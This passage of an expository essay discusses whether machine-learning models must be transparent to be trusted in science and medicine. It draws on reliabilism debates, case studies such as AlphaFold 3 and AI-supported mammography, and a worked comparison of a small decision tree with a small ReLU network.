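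A visible error can also mislead people. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) examined models that first detect features a person can name and then make a prediction from them. When people saw that the model had got a feature wrong, they became less likely to accept its prediction, even if the prediction was right. This effect almost disappeared when they could correct the feature themselves. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people need to be able to follow an error through to the result to know whether it matters.

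Together, the experiments support having people with time and expertise examine a model before anyone relies on it. They give much weaker support for showing every doctor the formula.

### Errors that other people find

Many of the people best able to examine a model work outside the organisation that built it. In January 2020, McKinney and colleagues at Google Health reported in *Nature* that an AI system for breast-cancer screening had outperformed radiologists in some settings. They did not release the training code, saying that it depended heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware.

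Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, objected that nobody else could reproduce the work. For two of the system's three neural networks, the paper did not give the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. It also omitted the settings for the random changes made to the images during training. Haibe-Kains and colleagues accepted that patients' data might have to stay private, but did not think this excused withholding code. If the data could not be public, they wanted at least some independent investigators to have access. Without such access, they wrote, the paper amounted to "a promotion of a closed technology".

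In a published reply, McKinney and colleagues agreed that transparency was important and supplied the missing settings. They pointed out that any researcher could apply for access to the larger of their two datasets, and another group had already published results from it. The other dataset belonged to an American hospital system, so they had no right to share it. Much of their code built on software that Google had already released, and they considered most of the rest useless to outsiders because it moved data and coordinated Google's computers.

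They also declined to release the trained model. Regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, and people might misuse it without supervision. Companies need to earn money from medical technology to keep developing it. Attackers might also be able to recover information about the training data from the model's parameters.

These are reasonable objections to putting the model on a public website, but they are less convincing against letting a few independent investigators examine it under supervision. The missing settings are a modest example of why science needs outsiders, since it was people outside Google who noticed that the original paper had left them out.

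A similar dispute followed in May 2024, when Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature*. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures that proteins form with other molecules, such as DNA or drugs. The paper outlined the algorithm in pseudocode, which a computer can't run, but didn't include the actual code. Outsiders could use the model through a website that limited how many predictions they could make each day and which molecules they could study.

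More than a thousand researchers signed an open letter protesting that they could not properly test the model or build on it. *Nature*'s editors defended the exception to their usual code policy, partly because they wanted companies to publish their research rather than keep it private. Soon after publication, DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use within six months. It did so in November 2024, and academics could also request the trained parameters. By then, several other groups had built their own versions.

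The rival versions reflect well on DeepMind, since they suggest the published description was good enough for a skilled group to work from. But rebuilding a large model takes months and a lot of computing power. A rebuilt model also has different parameters, so a researcher who finds an error in it does not know whether the original makes the same one.

Both disputes were about disclosure. Disclosure lets a chemist test AlphaFold 3 on new molecules, but not trace why it placed a particular atom where it did. Science relies on outsiders to find errors, which is a direct argument for disclosure. It is an argument for transparency only where tracing a result could help outsiders find errors that testing would miss, as with the asthma rule.

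Disclosing information that doesn't show how a model works may even make its errors harder to find. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) asked people to judge a model that based its decisions only on race and gender. Participants who received such information, about the model's training data and overall accuracy, agreed with the model more often and trusted it more than those who didn't. Only a minority of all participants described it as unfair or biased.

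### Explaining by parts and their relations

Another of Creel's reasons for wanting transparency is that scientists want to explain things as well as predict them. This reason would apply even to a model that never made a mistake. According to one influential view in philosophy, to explain something is to describe its mechanism, the parts whose activities and organisation produce the outcome. For example, you can explain how a bicycle moves by describing how the pedals turn the chain, which turns the back wheel.

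A mechanistic explanation has to identify the parts of a system and the causal relations among them. A person who can see only the inputs and outputs of an opaque model cannot identify either, so she cannot use the model to give such an explanation. Creel's example is the Large Hadron Collider, where detectors record about 600 million particle collisions per second and a sorting procedure keeps only about 100 of them. Physicists have considered using deep learning for the sorting, but some objected because nobody would be able to reconstruct why the system kept some collisions and discarded others. Two researchers working on the idea conceded that such a neural network would probably offer little insight into new physics.

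Buijsman and Durán report that Srećković and colleagues distinguish explaining why a model made a prediction from explaining the phenomenon it predicts. Tracing provides the first kind of explanation. It provides the second only if the steps in the model correspond to causes in the world, and models that learn from data search for correlations, whether or not those correlations reflect causes.

Anyone could trace a result from the pneumonia project's logistic regression and see that a history of asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk by a fixed amount. This explains the prediction but not why asthmatic patients survived. The researchers understood that only because they knew how hospitals treated these patients.

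A model's steps correspond more closely to the process being studied in some sciences than in others. A traditional climate model contains equations for physical processes such as convection, so a scientist who follows its steps is also following a description of the atmosphere. Buijsman and Durán think neuroscience may be a special case for neural networks, because researchers can treat the artificial neurons as simplified versions of real ones. They advise caution even there, because changing a few pixels can make a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon, a mistake human brains do not make.

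Sullivan, in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, argues that much of the problem lies outside the model. She compares two neural networks, one that identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles and one that classifies people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. They work in roughly the same way and are about equally opaque. But doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, whereas the supposed relation between faces and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial. Sullivan concludes that the first network can give people more understanding than the second, because more evidence connects it to the phenomenon it models. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

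If Sullivan is right, an opaque model can sometimes help a scientist gain understanding. A chemist might use one to pick out a promising compound and then find out in the laboratory how the compound works. Creel's argument still holds when the scientist wants the model's own steps to be the explanation. The scientist then needs to be able to follow those steps and to have evidence that they match what happens in the world.

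### A value in itself or a means to truth

Transparency helps scientists find errors and explain results, but it might also be valuable in itself, as part of what makes a scientific result good. Philosophers of science call the qualities that help science reach truth or knowledge "epistemic values". Thomas Kuhn gave a well-known list of five in his 1977 essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*. He was writing about how scientists choose between theories, but one can apply the list to models.

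| Kuhn's value | What a theory with this value does | What tracing can add |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Agrees with observations | Little directly, since tests measure it |
| Consistency | Contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories | Doctors could see that the asthma rule contradicted medical knowledge |
| Scope | Applies beyond the cases it was designed for | A rule may turn out to depend on local habits, such as whom a hospital sends to intensive care |
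| Simplicity | Brings order to facts that would otherwise seem unrelated | Little, though simpler models are often easier to trace |
| Fruitfulness | Leads to new findings | The odd heart-rate curve led researchers to a gap in their data |

Transparency is not one of Kuhn's values, and it would not fit easily among them, because they describe a theory and how it relates to evidence or to other theories, whereas a model's transparency also depends on who is trying to trace it. But without transparency, it is hard to judge a model by anything except its accuracy. Consistency is the clearest example, because a doctor cannot compare a rule with medical knowledge if she does not know the model contains it.

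In *Epistemic Values and the Argument from Inductive Risk* (2010), the philosopher Daniel Steel offers a way to classify a quality like this. An epistemic value is intrinsic if having it either amounts to attaining truth or is necessary for truth. Internal consistency is intrinsic, because a theory that contradicts itself cannot be true. A value is extrinsic if it helps people reach the truth without being a sign or requirement of truth. Testability is extrinsic, since many false theories are easy to test, but scientists who propose testable theories are more likely to discover their mistakes.

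Transparency, like testability, does not guarantee truth and is not necessary for it. If the hospital's toy rule added 60 points for every unit of blood pressure below 120, instead of 0.6, it would be absurd but just as easy to trace. A neural network that nobody can follow may still give the right answer.

Following a model may still be part of scientists' goal when its steps describe a real mechanism, as the equations for convection do. But Beisbart and Räz concede that not every model is worth understanding for its own sake, and the pneumonia researchers wanted to understand the disease rather than the model.

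If transparency is a means, how much of it scientists need depends on what else they can check and on what happens if they are wrong. Sullivan argues that when wrongly accepting a model would do more harm, people should demand more evidence from outside the model and need to know more about the inferences it makes. An astronomer who sorts galaxies by shape can probably tolerate an opaque model, since a misclassified galaxy harms nobody. The pneumonia researchers had to consider patients who might die at home, so they gave up some accuracy for a model they could read and correct.

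## Whether a result can be trusted without being traced

The researchers in the pneumonia project rejected their neural networks because they could not tell what else might be wrong with the networks. That was a practical judgement about one project. A much stronger claim is that nobody is justified in believing a model's result unless someone can trace how it was produced. If this is true, a doctor who acts on an opaque model's result is only guessing, even if the model has been right a thousand times before.

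Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, reconstruct the reasoning behind this claim in order to resist its conclusion. In outline:

1. Anyone who believes a model's result needs a justification for it.
2. The justification consists of the steps that produced the result, so someone must be able to see those steps and check them.
3. Many models take more steps than any human could see and check.
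4. So nobody is justified in believing the results of those models.

Durán and Formanek discuss Julian Newman's view that well-designed programs are not opaque, because their builders divide them into modules and can correct each module separately. They reply that modular programming works partly by hiding details from the people who use each module. Newman's approach is also hard to apply to a neural network, because training sets all its weights together.

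Most critics of the argument instead deny that the justification has to come from the model's own steps.

### Reliability in place of tracing

Durán and Formanek's alternative is computational reliabilism, the view that people can be justified in believing a computed result because a reliable process produced it. They adapt it from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a bad machine may just have been lucky. Their definition, slightly reworded, is:

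> If a person comes to believe a claim as a result of a reliable computer simulation, they are justified in believing it at that time.

"Reliable" means that the process tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Nobody has to follow its steps. But people do need some way to tell which simulations are reliable, and Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence:

- Verification shows that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation shows that its results match measurements.
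- In robustness analysis, researchers build models with different structures and see whether they agree. One team, for example, compared an epidemic simulation that represented individual Italians with one that divided the population into cells on a map.
- A method may have a history of working, or of failing, in earlier projects.
- Experts can judge whether a simulation makes sense. Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence by itself, because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

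In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the view to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types: technical performance, including accuracy; how well the model incorporates scientific knowledge; and how its results fare when other scientists debate and test them. He thinks accuracy alone is never enough. His main example is a neural network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces.

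Wu and Zhang used more than 1,850 identity photographs, and the network reached an AUC of 0.954. To rule out overfitting, they retrained it with the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" assigned at random, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give. The network had therefore picked up some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still calls it unreliable because nothing connected its categories to research on crime, such as work on social and psychological causes.

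He also thinks transparency would not have helped, because it is circular to justify a network's output by pointing to the functions that computed it. This seems to overlook that tracing a result can give us reason to reject it, even if it may not be enough to justify believing it. A criminologist who could trace a network's verdict on a man to the curve of his mouth would have an excellent reason to reject that verdict.

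Durán's later definition is also more demanding than the original. In 2018, a reliable process was enough for justification, but under the 2026 definition a person is justified if and only if the system is reliable. Taken literally, this means someone who checks every step of a short calculation by hand is not justified in believing the answer if the program that produced it usually goes wrong. Durán describes the definition as provisional, and he doesn't need the stronger version to show that tracing is unnecessary.

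### Whether reliability carries over to the next case

Under Goldman's original theory, a process only has to be reliable, and nobody has to know that it is. This is little help to a hospital deciding whether to use a model. Durán and Formanek therefore add that researchers must be able to give reasons for thinking their methods reliable. Those reasons may depend on further methods, which may be opaque too. For example, a simulation that starts from a random arrangement of people is only as reliable as the program that generates the random numbers. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of methods ends.

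In medicine, doctors can often check a model's results against outcomes they can count, such as deaths. It is harder for them to judge whether a result is right for the current patient, because the counts come from earlier ones.

According to Durán, IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations came close to what local doctors thought best. Agreement with doctors is an imperfect measure, since the doctors could be wrong, but he concludes that a system may be reliable in one place and not in another.

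The same thing can happen inside one hospital. Suppose a model that gives yes-or-no predictions is right for 95% of 9,900 ordinary patients, but for only 40% of 100 patients with a rare blood disorder. Its overall accuracy is 94.5%, almost the same as for ordinary patients, even though a coin toss would be right more often for patients with the disorder. A doctor treating one of those 100 patients needs to know which figure applies to that patient. If nobody has tested the model separately on patients with the disorder, tracing may be the only way to find out that it doesn't take the disorder into account.

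Paul Humphreys, whose definition of opacity Creel uses, raised the related objection that one terrible error can destroy the grounds for trusting a system even if it hardly changes the percentage of correct results. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates this with the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance software included modules that had worked properly on Ariane 4. On the new rocket, the software tried to store a velocity in a space too small for the number, and the rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch.

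Durán responds by separating random errors from systematic ones. If an error does not recur when people rerun the program under similar conditions, they can treat it as bad luck and keep trusting the program. If it recurs, they should look for a gap in the evidence that made the program seem reliable. This test is not very helpful for neural networks. A trained network that classifies images or predicts risks normally gives the same result for the same input, so nearly all its errors would count as systematic.

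A gap in a program's assessment can also be hard to find until someone has been harmed. Durán describes the case of NarxCare, a program that scores people's risk of misusing drugs. It wrongly flagged a patient because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Durán says, correctly, that the assessment of the program lacked a check on whose drugs they were. But to add this check before the error, somebody would have had to think of pets. Anyone who could trace her score would have found the prescriptions immediately.

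Reliability also depends on the user. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, consider a rescue robot whose screen shows the message "door, 100%". An inexperienced police officer may conclude there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limitations will be more cautious. So the same message can be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another. Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the more moral harm mistakes would do, the more often a system must be right to count as reliable. Since most users cannot judge any of this themselves, they would have to depend on certification by others.

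*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) argues that features inside a system may be indispensable to its reliability. The Ariane case supports this. Past flights were good evidence about the old rocket, but to know whether that evidence applied to the new one, an engineer needed to know how large a velocity the software could store.

### Medicines whose mechanism nobody knew

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, being able to verify that a model is accurate can matter more than being able to explain its results. He compares such models to treatments, since doctors have often relied on ones they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone worked out its mechanism, and they still prescribe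 lithium for bipolar disorder without being sure how it works.

The comparison with drugs is a good reply to the view that tracing is always necessary. Few people would say that a doctor in 1950 had no justification for believing that aspirin relieves headaches. But the comparison also suggests that accuracy on old records is not enough, because a drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, while a test on held-out records measures whether a model's predictions match what happened to patients whose care did not depend on the model. The pneumonia networks did well on such a test, but the researchers still judged them too risky to use.

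The closest equivalent to a drug trial is an experiment in which a model influences the care of some patients and not others. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to one of two kinds of breast-cancer screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

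Screening with the software caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, although a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. This comparison matters because a higher detection rate can include slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed anyone, while a cancer that appears between screenings is more likely to be one that screening should have caught. On this measure, the trial gives good evidence that the software did no serious harm, but not that it prevented such cancers.

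These conclusions did not require anyone to trace how a score was produced. The trial also tested the software together with the radiologists who used it, as Schmidt and Blatt's argument requires. But the results are averages from Swedish screening with a particular piece of software. They do not show whether an individual woman's low score is right. A clinic in another country, with different equipment and fewer radiologists, cannot assume it would get the same results. And unlike a pill, the software may change with the supplier's next update.

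### Results that something else confirms

A scientist can also use a model's result without believing it. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) relies on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at an idea and what justifies it. He argues that when an opaque model suggests an idea, its opacity does not matter if scientists then justify the idea in some other way.

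One of his cases comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops tangled in space. Mathematicians describe a knot both by its geometry, such as the volume of the space around it, and by its algebra, which includes a whole number called the signature. They suspected the two were connected but did not know how, so they trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometric measurements. The network was right for about 78% of knots outside its training data, compared with about 25% for guessing.

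This persuaded them that there was something to find. They then measured how strongly each input affected the network's error, and three inputs stood out: a real number λ, and the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ. From these they defined a new quantity, the "natural slope", which is the real part of λ/μ. Their first conjecture about how it related to the signature was false, as they discovered by constructing unusual knots that violated it. They revised the conjecture and proved that, for every knot K of the kind they were studying,

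|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

where σ is the signature, vol is the volume, inj measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes, and c is a fixed number. The proof does not mention the network. If the network had been wrong about every knot, the theorem would still be true.

Duede argues that measuring the effect of each input only saved the mathematicians time, because they could have found the same three inputs by trying different combinations. On this view, even if the measurement counts as looking inside the network, their result didn't depend on it.

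Duede's argument does not extend to cases where the model's result is itself the finding. In those cases, he thinks opacity usually prevents scientists from evaluating the reasons for the result. He wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet established grounds for calling a network's results reliable beyond its accuracy on test data. Durán tries to supply such grounds with his other types of evidence.

The hospital could try to follow Duede's advice by treating the 32% only as a prompt to examine the patient again. The examination, rather than the model, would then justify whatever the doctor did. This would protect patients from false alarms, but not from missed cases. If the model gives a dangerously ill patient a risk of 2%, no one is prompted to examine the patient again, and the hospital is still relying on the model.

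Mathematical results can be confirmed much more strongly. In November 2026 an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. The conjecture implies that, for most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has certified the proof, and that human experts have also read and understood it.

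Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. If the check succeeds, the formal statement being proved holds for every case it covers, including rare ones. The mammography trial could show far less about the next woman. But Lean's check applies only to that one statement and gives no assurance about the next thing the AI system writes. People also still have to confirm that the statement, as written in Lean, means what mathematicians mean by the conjecture.

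The proof partly supports the idea that justification requires steps someone can check, since Lean and the experts checked every step. But nobody needed to trace the calculation inside the AI model that produced those steps. The argument for necessity wrongly assumes that the steps that justify a result must be the same as the steps that produced it.

### Understanding and other goals

A scientist might be justified in believing a result without understanding the phenomenon it concerns. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to understanding phenomena through opaque models is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than opacity.

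In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling published a very simple simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated. He placed two kinds of coin on a board and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated, even though the rule allowed coins to stay where most of their neighbours were of the other kind.

A person can learn from this model without knowing which coin moved when, or whether it ran on a computer or a checkerboard. But the model showed only that mild preferences could produce segregation. Many years passed before researchers tested whether real people's preferences contributed to segregation, and even then the evidence was limited. Nobody had changed the model in the meantime. Sullivan says the model would not have explained segregation at all if the evidence had shown that all of it came from institutional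 racism.

Räz and Beisbart replied in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022) that Sullivan's conclusion depends on what "understanding" means. They accept that an opaque network can provide some understanding in a weak sense. But they argue that people's poor understanding of the networks limits how much the networks can provide in a stronger sense, which requires being able to explain why something happens.

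They seem right about explanation. Schelling's model is a favourable example for Sullivan because everyone knows its rule, and only the details of each run are hidden. With a neural network, people don't know the rule itself. Evidence can show that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, but a doctor who doesn't know which features the network responds to cannot use the network to explain how the two are related. Sullivan is right, though, that tracing the network would not supply the medical evidence.

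Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, holds that how much opacity matters depends on the scientist's goal. He defines epistemic control as scientists' control over their methods, which requires that a method behave in line with the field's standards and that at least one scientist be able to follow how it works in terms the field accepts. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

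Ratti's example is cancer research. Biologists who want to explain the mechanism by which a tumour develops get little help from a large opaque model, because they cannot match the relations inside it to relations between genes or cells. Other researchers may only want to sort tumours into types. They can compare the model's groups with clinical and laboratory measurements, so he thinks the model's opacity does not reduce their control for this purpose.

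He also warns that if the best available tools are good at sorting and poor at explaining, biologists may drift towards questions about sorting and neglect mechanisms. Testing a model's reliability would not reveal this shift, because the model might do everything its users ask of it.

### When an outside check can replace tracing

Astronomy is a hard test for trust without tracing, because nobody can visit a black hole to see whether a picture of it is right. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to make such pictures. Its data are so sparse that many different images would fit them, and analysis is slow: the famous image published in 2019 used observations from 2017. Machine learning could speed up the work. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, propose conditions for trusting it without opening the model:

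- The training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- Researchers should keep track of biases that their choices introduce.
- They should test the model in areas that they have already explored by other means.
- If they go beyond those areas, the model's results should agree with results from independent methods.

The first three are enough for routine observations of familiar objects. Doboszewski and Elder give the example of a search for asteroid trails in Hubble Space Telescope images. Volunteers found 1,488 trails, which researchers used to train a neural network. The network found 2,487 possible new trails, and scientists confirmed 1,701 of them. Almost a third went unconfirmed, so the list is trustworthy largely because people checked it. But checking what the network found would not reveal the trails it missed.

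Researchers trained a network on simulated galaxies to estimate how much matter the universe contains, and it could get within about 10% of the right answer from a single galaxy. But networks trained on one set of simulations failed on galaxies from another, and nobody could easily tell why. If the network had learned a quirk of one simulation program, testing it on more galaxies from that program would not have revealed the problem.

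The other is PRIMO, a machine learning method that produced a picture of a black hole about twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO is not a neural network, and Doboszewski and Elder do not regard its algorithm as especially opaque. They worry that the extra detail is finer than the telescope can resolve. It comes from patterns in simulations, and no independent observation can yet confirm it. They think the finer details may be worth exploring but that nobody should draw firm conclusions from them. Tracing PRIMO's steps would show where the detail came from, but not whether the black hole looks like that.

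These examples suggest when an outside check can replace tracing. Someone must be able to verify the results without relying on the model. The test cases must resemble those the model will be used on, and there must be enough of them to expose the errors that matter. The check must also measure what people care about, and accuracy on the pneumonia records did not.

Rare cases are the most obvious weakness. Even in the Swedish trial, which had roughly 53,000 women in the AI group, a fault that affected one woman in 100,000 would more likely than not have affected nobody. A single case would have made almost no difference to the averages. A formal proof avoids this problem, but few answers in medicine can be proved.

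Changes in the population are harder to anticipate. Durán describes a face-recognition system that works well until a pandemic, when people start wearing masks. The earlier tests were sound, but they no longer apply. A user who knows that the system depends on the shape of the mouth can predict on the first day that it will fail, but someone who knows only its past accuracy has to wait for mistakes and be able to notice them.

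When nobody knows the right answer, as with the finest details of a black hole, the best substitute for comparing a result with it is to check whether independent methods agree. This check is weaker because the methods may share a mistake, as the Dark Energy Survey's two programs could have. If no independent methods exist and nobody can trace the result, scientists can treat it as a conjecture, but they are not yet justified in believing it.

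## How a decision tree and a neural network reach a result

Whether anyone can trace a result depends partly on the kind of model that produced it. Decision trees are the textbook example of a traceable model, and neural networks of an opaque one. But either can be small enough to work through by hand, and comparing a small tree with a small network makes it easier to see why some results are hard to trace.

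### Growing a tree

Suppose a hospital wants to flag patients who are likely to deteriorate, and it has the records of eight earlier patients.

| Patient | Temperature (°C) | Pulse (beats per minute) | Deteriorated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.0 | 98 | No |
| 2 | 37.5 | 110 | No |
| 3 | 38.0 | 100 | No |
| 4 | 38.5 | 96 | Yes |
| 5 | 39.0 | 104 | Yes |
| 6 | 39.5 | 86 | No |
| 7 | 40.0 | 90 | No |
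| 8 | 40.5 | 120 | Yes |

To build a tree from these records, a computer tries every available yes-or-no test, such as whether the temperature is above 38.0 °C or the pulse is above 96. Each test divides the patients into two groups. In the method Räz describes, the computer uses each group's average outcome as its prediction for that group, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and chooses the test that gives the smallest error.

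Before any test, the prediction for everyone is 3/8, or 0.375. The total error is the sum of the squared differences between this prediction and each patient's outcome, which is 1.875. A cut-off at 38.0 °C puts the first three patients in one group. None of them deteriorated, so their error is zero. Three of the other five did, which leaves an error of 1.2. Every other test leaves a larger error, and the best one for pulse, a cut-off at 110, leaves 1.43. The tree therefore starts by testing whether the temperature is above 38.0 °C.

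The computer then repeats the search within each group. The three cooler patients need no further test. Among the five with a fever, a pulse cut-off of 90 separates those who deteriorated from those who did not, and the error falls to zero. The finished tree flags patients with a temperature above 38.0 °C and a pulse above 90.

Real records are rarely this tidy, and a tree that keeps growing tends to overfit them. The builder therefore stops the tree at a certain size and then prunes it, removing tests until the tree reaches a chosen balance between size and accuracy.

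Räz also notes that small changes in the records can produce a different tree. If patient 1's pulse had been 88 instead of 98, a pulse cut-off of 90 would have been exactly as good a first test as the one for temperature. This tree would flag the same patients whichever test came first, but in a larger tree a different first test can change everything below it.

### Training a network

A neural network does arithmetic on its inputs, so it helps to put them on similar scales. Let x1 be the number of degrees above 37 °C, and let x2 be the number of heartbeats per minute above 80, divided by 20. In these units the tree flags a patient if x1 is above 1 and x2 is above 0.5. A small network for the same task might compute:

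h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

score = 1.5 × h1 − h2 − 0.5

The network flags the patient if the score is positive. The quantities h1 and h2 are its hidden units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and replaces a negative total with zero. A unit is "on" when its total is positive and "off" otherwise. Engineers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and most of the mathematical results below are about networks of these units.

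The builder decides how many units the network has and how they connect. Training then sets its nine weights, including the constants. For each weight, the computer works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would reduce the error on the training records. It then moves each weight a little in whichever direction reduces the error, and repeats this many times.

The nine weights above are illustrative, but they classify seven of the eight patients correctly. The exception is patient 4, who deteriorated but has a score of −0.75. Changing the weight on h2 from −1 to −0.9 would raise this patient's score to −0.68, an improvement, but it would also raise the score of patient 7, who did not deteriorate, from −0.75 to −0.5. Training has to balance such effects across all the records and all the weights at once.

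As a result, part of the tree is easier to justify than part of the network. Anyone with the eight records can see why the first cut-off is 38.0 °C, since that test reduced the error from 1.875 to 1.2, more than any other. The weight of −1 on h2 has no comparable justification, because whether it is a good value depends on the other eight weights.

### One patient, two models

A new patient has a temperature of 40.0 °C and a pulse of 100, so x1 is 3 and x2 is 1. The tree flags the patient because the temperature is above 38.0 °C and the pulse is above 90. In the network, h1 is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 and h2 is 3 − 1 = 2. The score is 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the network also flags the patient.

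Both models flag this patient, but they would stop doing so at different pulses. With the temperature still at 40.0 °C, the tree stops flagging the patient when the pulse falls to 90, where x2 is 0.5. The network's score at this temperature is 2.5 × x2 − 2, which reaches zero when x2 is 0.8, so the network stops at a pulse of 96. If the pulse were 94, only the tree would flag the patient. A reader can work out these results by hand for either model.

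So a model can be a neural network without being opaque. The tree needed two comparisons and the network needed nine operations, counting each addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparison, but nine is still few enough to follow. The network is also easier to understand because h1 and h2 mean something. h1 measures how far fever and fast pulse together exceed a threshold. h2 measures how far the fever exceeds the pulse, each on its own scale, which a doctor might think of as a fever out of proportion to the pulse. She could then explain the score by saying that the patient's combined readings are high, but the pulse has not risen as much as the temperature.

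The doctor could not do this with a unit that added up forty measurements with weights such as 0.83 and −1.47. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) gives two reasons why a tree's classifications are easy to explain: each one depends on only a few decisions, and every decision uses the original inputs. In a network with many layers, only the first layer works directly on the inputs. Later layers work on the outputs of other units, so if the doctor cannot interpret those outputs, she cannot interpret the later calculations either.

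### What happens as a tree grows

A small tree is easy to understand as a whole because it divides all possible patients into a few simple groups. The example tree has three: patients without a fever, patients with a fever and a pulse of 90 or less, and patients with a fever and a faster pulse. Räz points out that the tests leading to a group also describe it. Repeatedly dividing groups in two keeps these descriptions simple, while dividing a chart of temperature and pulse into rectangles in some other way could produce rectangles that are complicated to describe.

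A small tree can also stay easy to understand when there are hundreds of inputs, because readers can ignore the ones it never tests. A statistics textbook that Räz quotes suggests that trees may be popular among medical scientists because they mimic the way a doctor thinks.

The number of leaves in a decision tree can double with each additional level of tests. A tree ten levels deep needs only ten tests for any one patient, but it can have 1,024 leaves. A doctor could quickly trace any single result, but to find out whether a faster pulse ever removes a flag, she would have to compare leaves throughout the tree.

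A large enough tree can match any function, however complicated, at any finite set of points. Räz concludes that only small trees are interpretable. He does not set a maximum size, because he thinks trees become gradually less interpretable as they grow.

### Turning the network into a tree

The example network can be rewritten as a tree, which makes the contrast between trees and networks look even less clear. Each hidden unit is either on or off, which gives four possible patterns. Within each pattern, the score is a linear formula.

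| h1 | h2 | Score | When the network flags the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0.5 × x1 + 2.5 × x2 − 3.5 | When x1 + 5 × x2 is above 7 |
| On | Off | 1.5 × x1 + 1.5 × x2 − 3.5 | When x1 + x2 is above 7/3 |
| Off | On | x2 − x1 − 0.5 | Never |
| Off | Off | −0.5 | Never |

The equivalent tree first tests whether x1 + x2 is above 2, which determines whether h1 is on. If h1 is off, the tree gives no flag. Otherwise, it tests whether x1 is above x2 and then applies the matching condition from the table. For the new patient, both units are on and x1 + 5 × x2 is 8, so the tree gives a flag, as the network did. The tree has four tests and five leaves.

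The table also shows that the network can flag a patient with a normal temperature, which tracing the new patient did not show. A patient with a temperature of 37.0 °C and a pulse of 140 has x1 = 0 and x2 = 3. Only h1 is on, and the total of 3 is above 7/3, so the network flags this patient, although the original tree would not.

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, argued that any neural network has an exactly equivalent tree. For a network of ReLU units, the tree is built as above, by testing whether each unit is on, layer by layer, and working out the resulting formula. For units with smooth activation functions, the tree needs infinitely many branches, and Aytekin admits that such a tree might not be useful.

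Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, formally stated the result for standard ReLU networks. Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, proved it layer by layer. Once the on-off pattern of the earlier layers is known, each unit's total in the next layer is a linear formula in the original inputs, so the tree can test that formula directly. A network with n units gives a tree about n levels deep.

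Converting a neural network into a decision tree can show what the network has learned. Aytekin trained a small network to calculate the square of a number between −2.5 and 2.5. The resulting tree had 16 leaves, but some paths were impossible, such as one requiring a number to be below −1.16 and also at least 0.32. Removing them left five leaves, each with its own straight-line formula. The outermost pieces began at −1.16 and 1, so Aytekin could see that the network had not learned that a number and its negative have the same square. He could also see that its answers would get worse far outside the training range, where the straight lines continue but the true curve bends away.

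### How large the equivalent tree can be

Larger networks have far more on-off patterns. With two inputs, each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line on a chart of temperature against pulse. The first line divides the chart into two regions. A second line can cross the first and add two more, a third can add three, and so on. Thirty lines therefore produce at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 466 regions. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) applied this kind of geometric count to neural networks.

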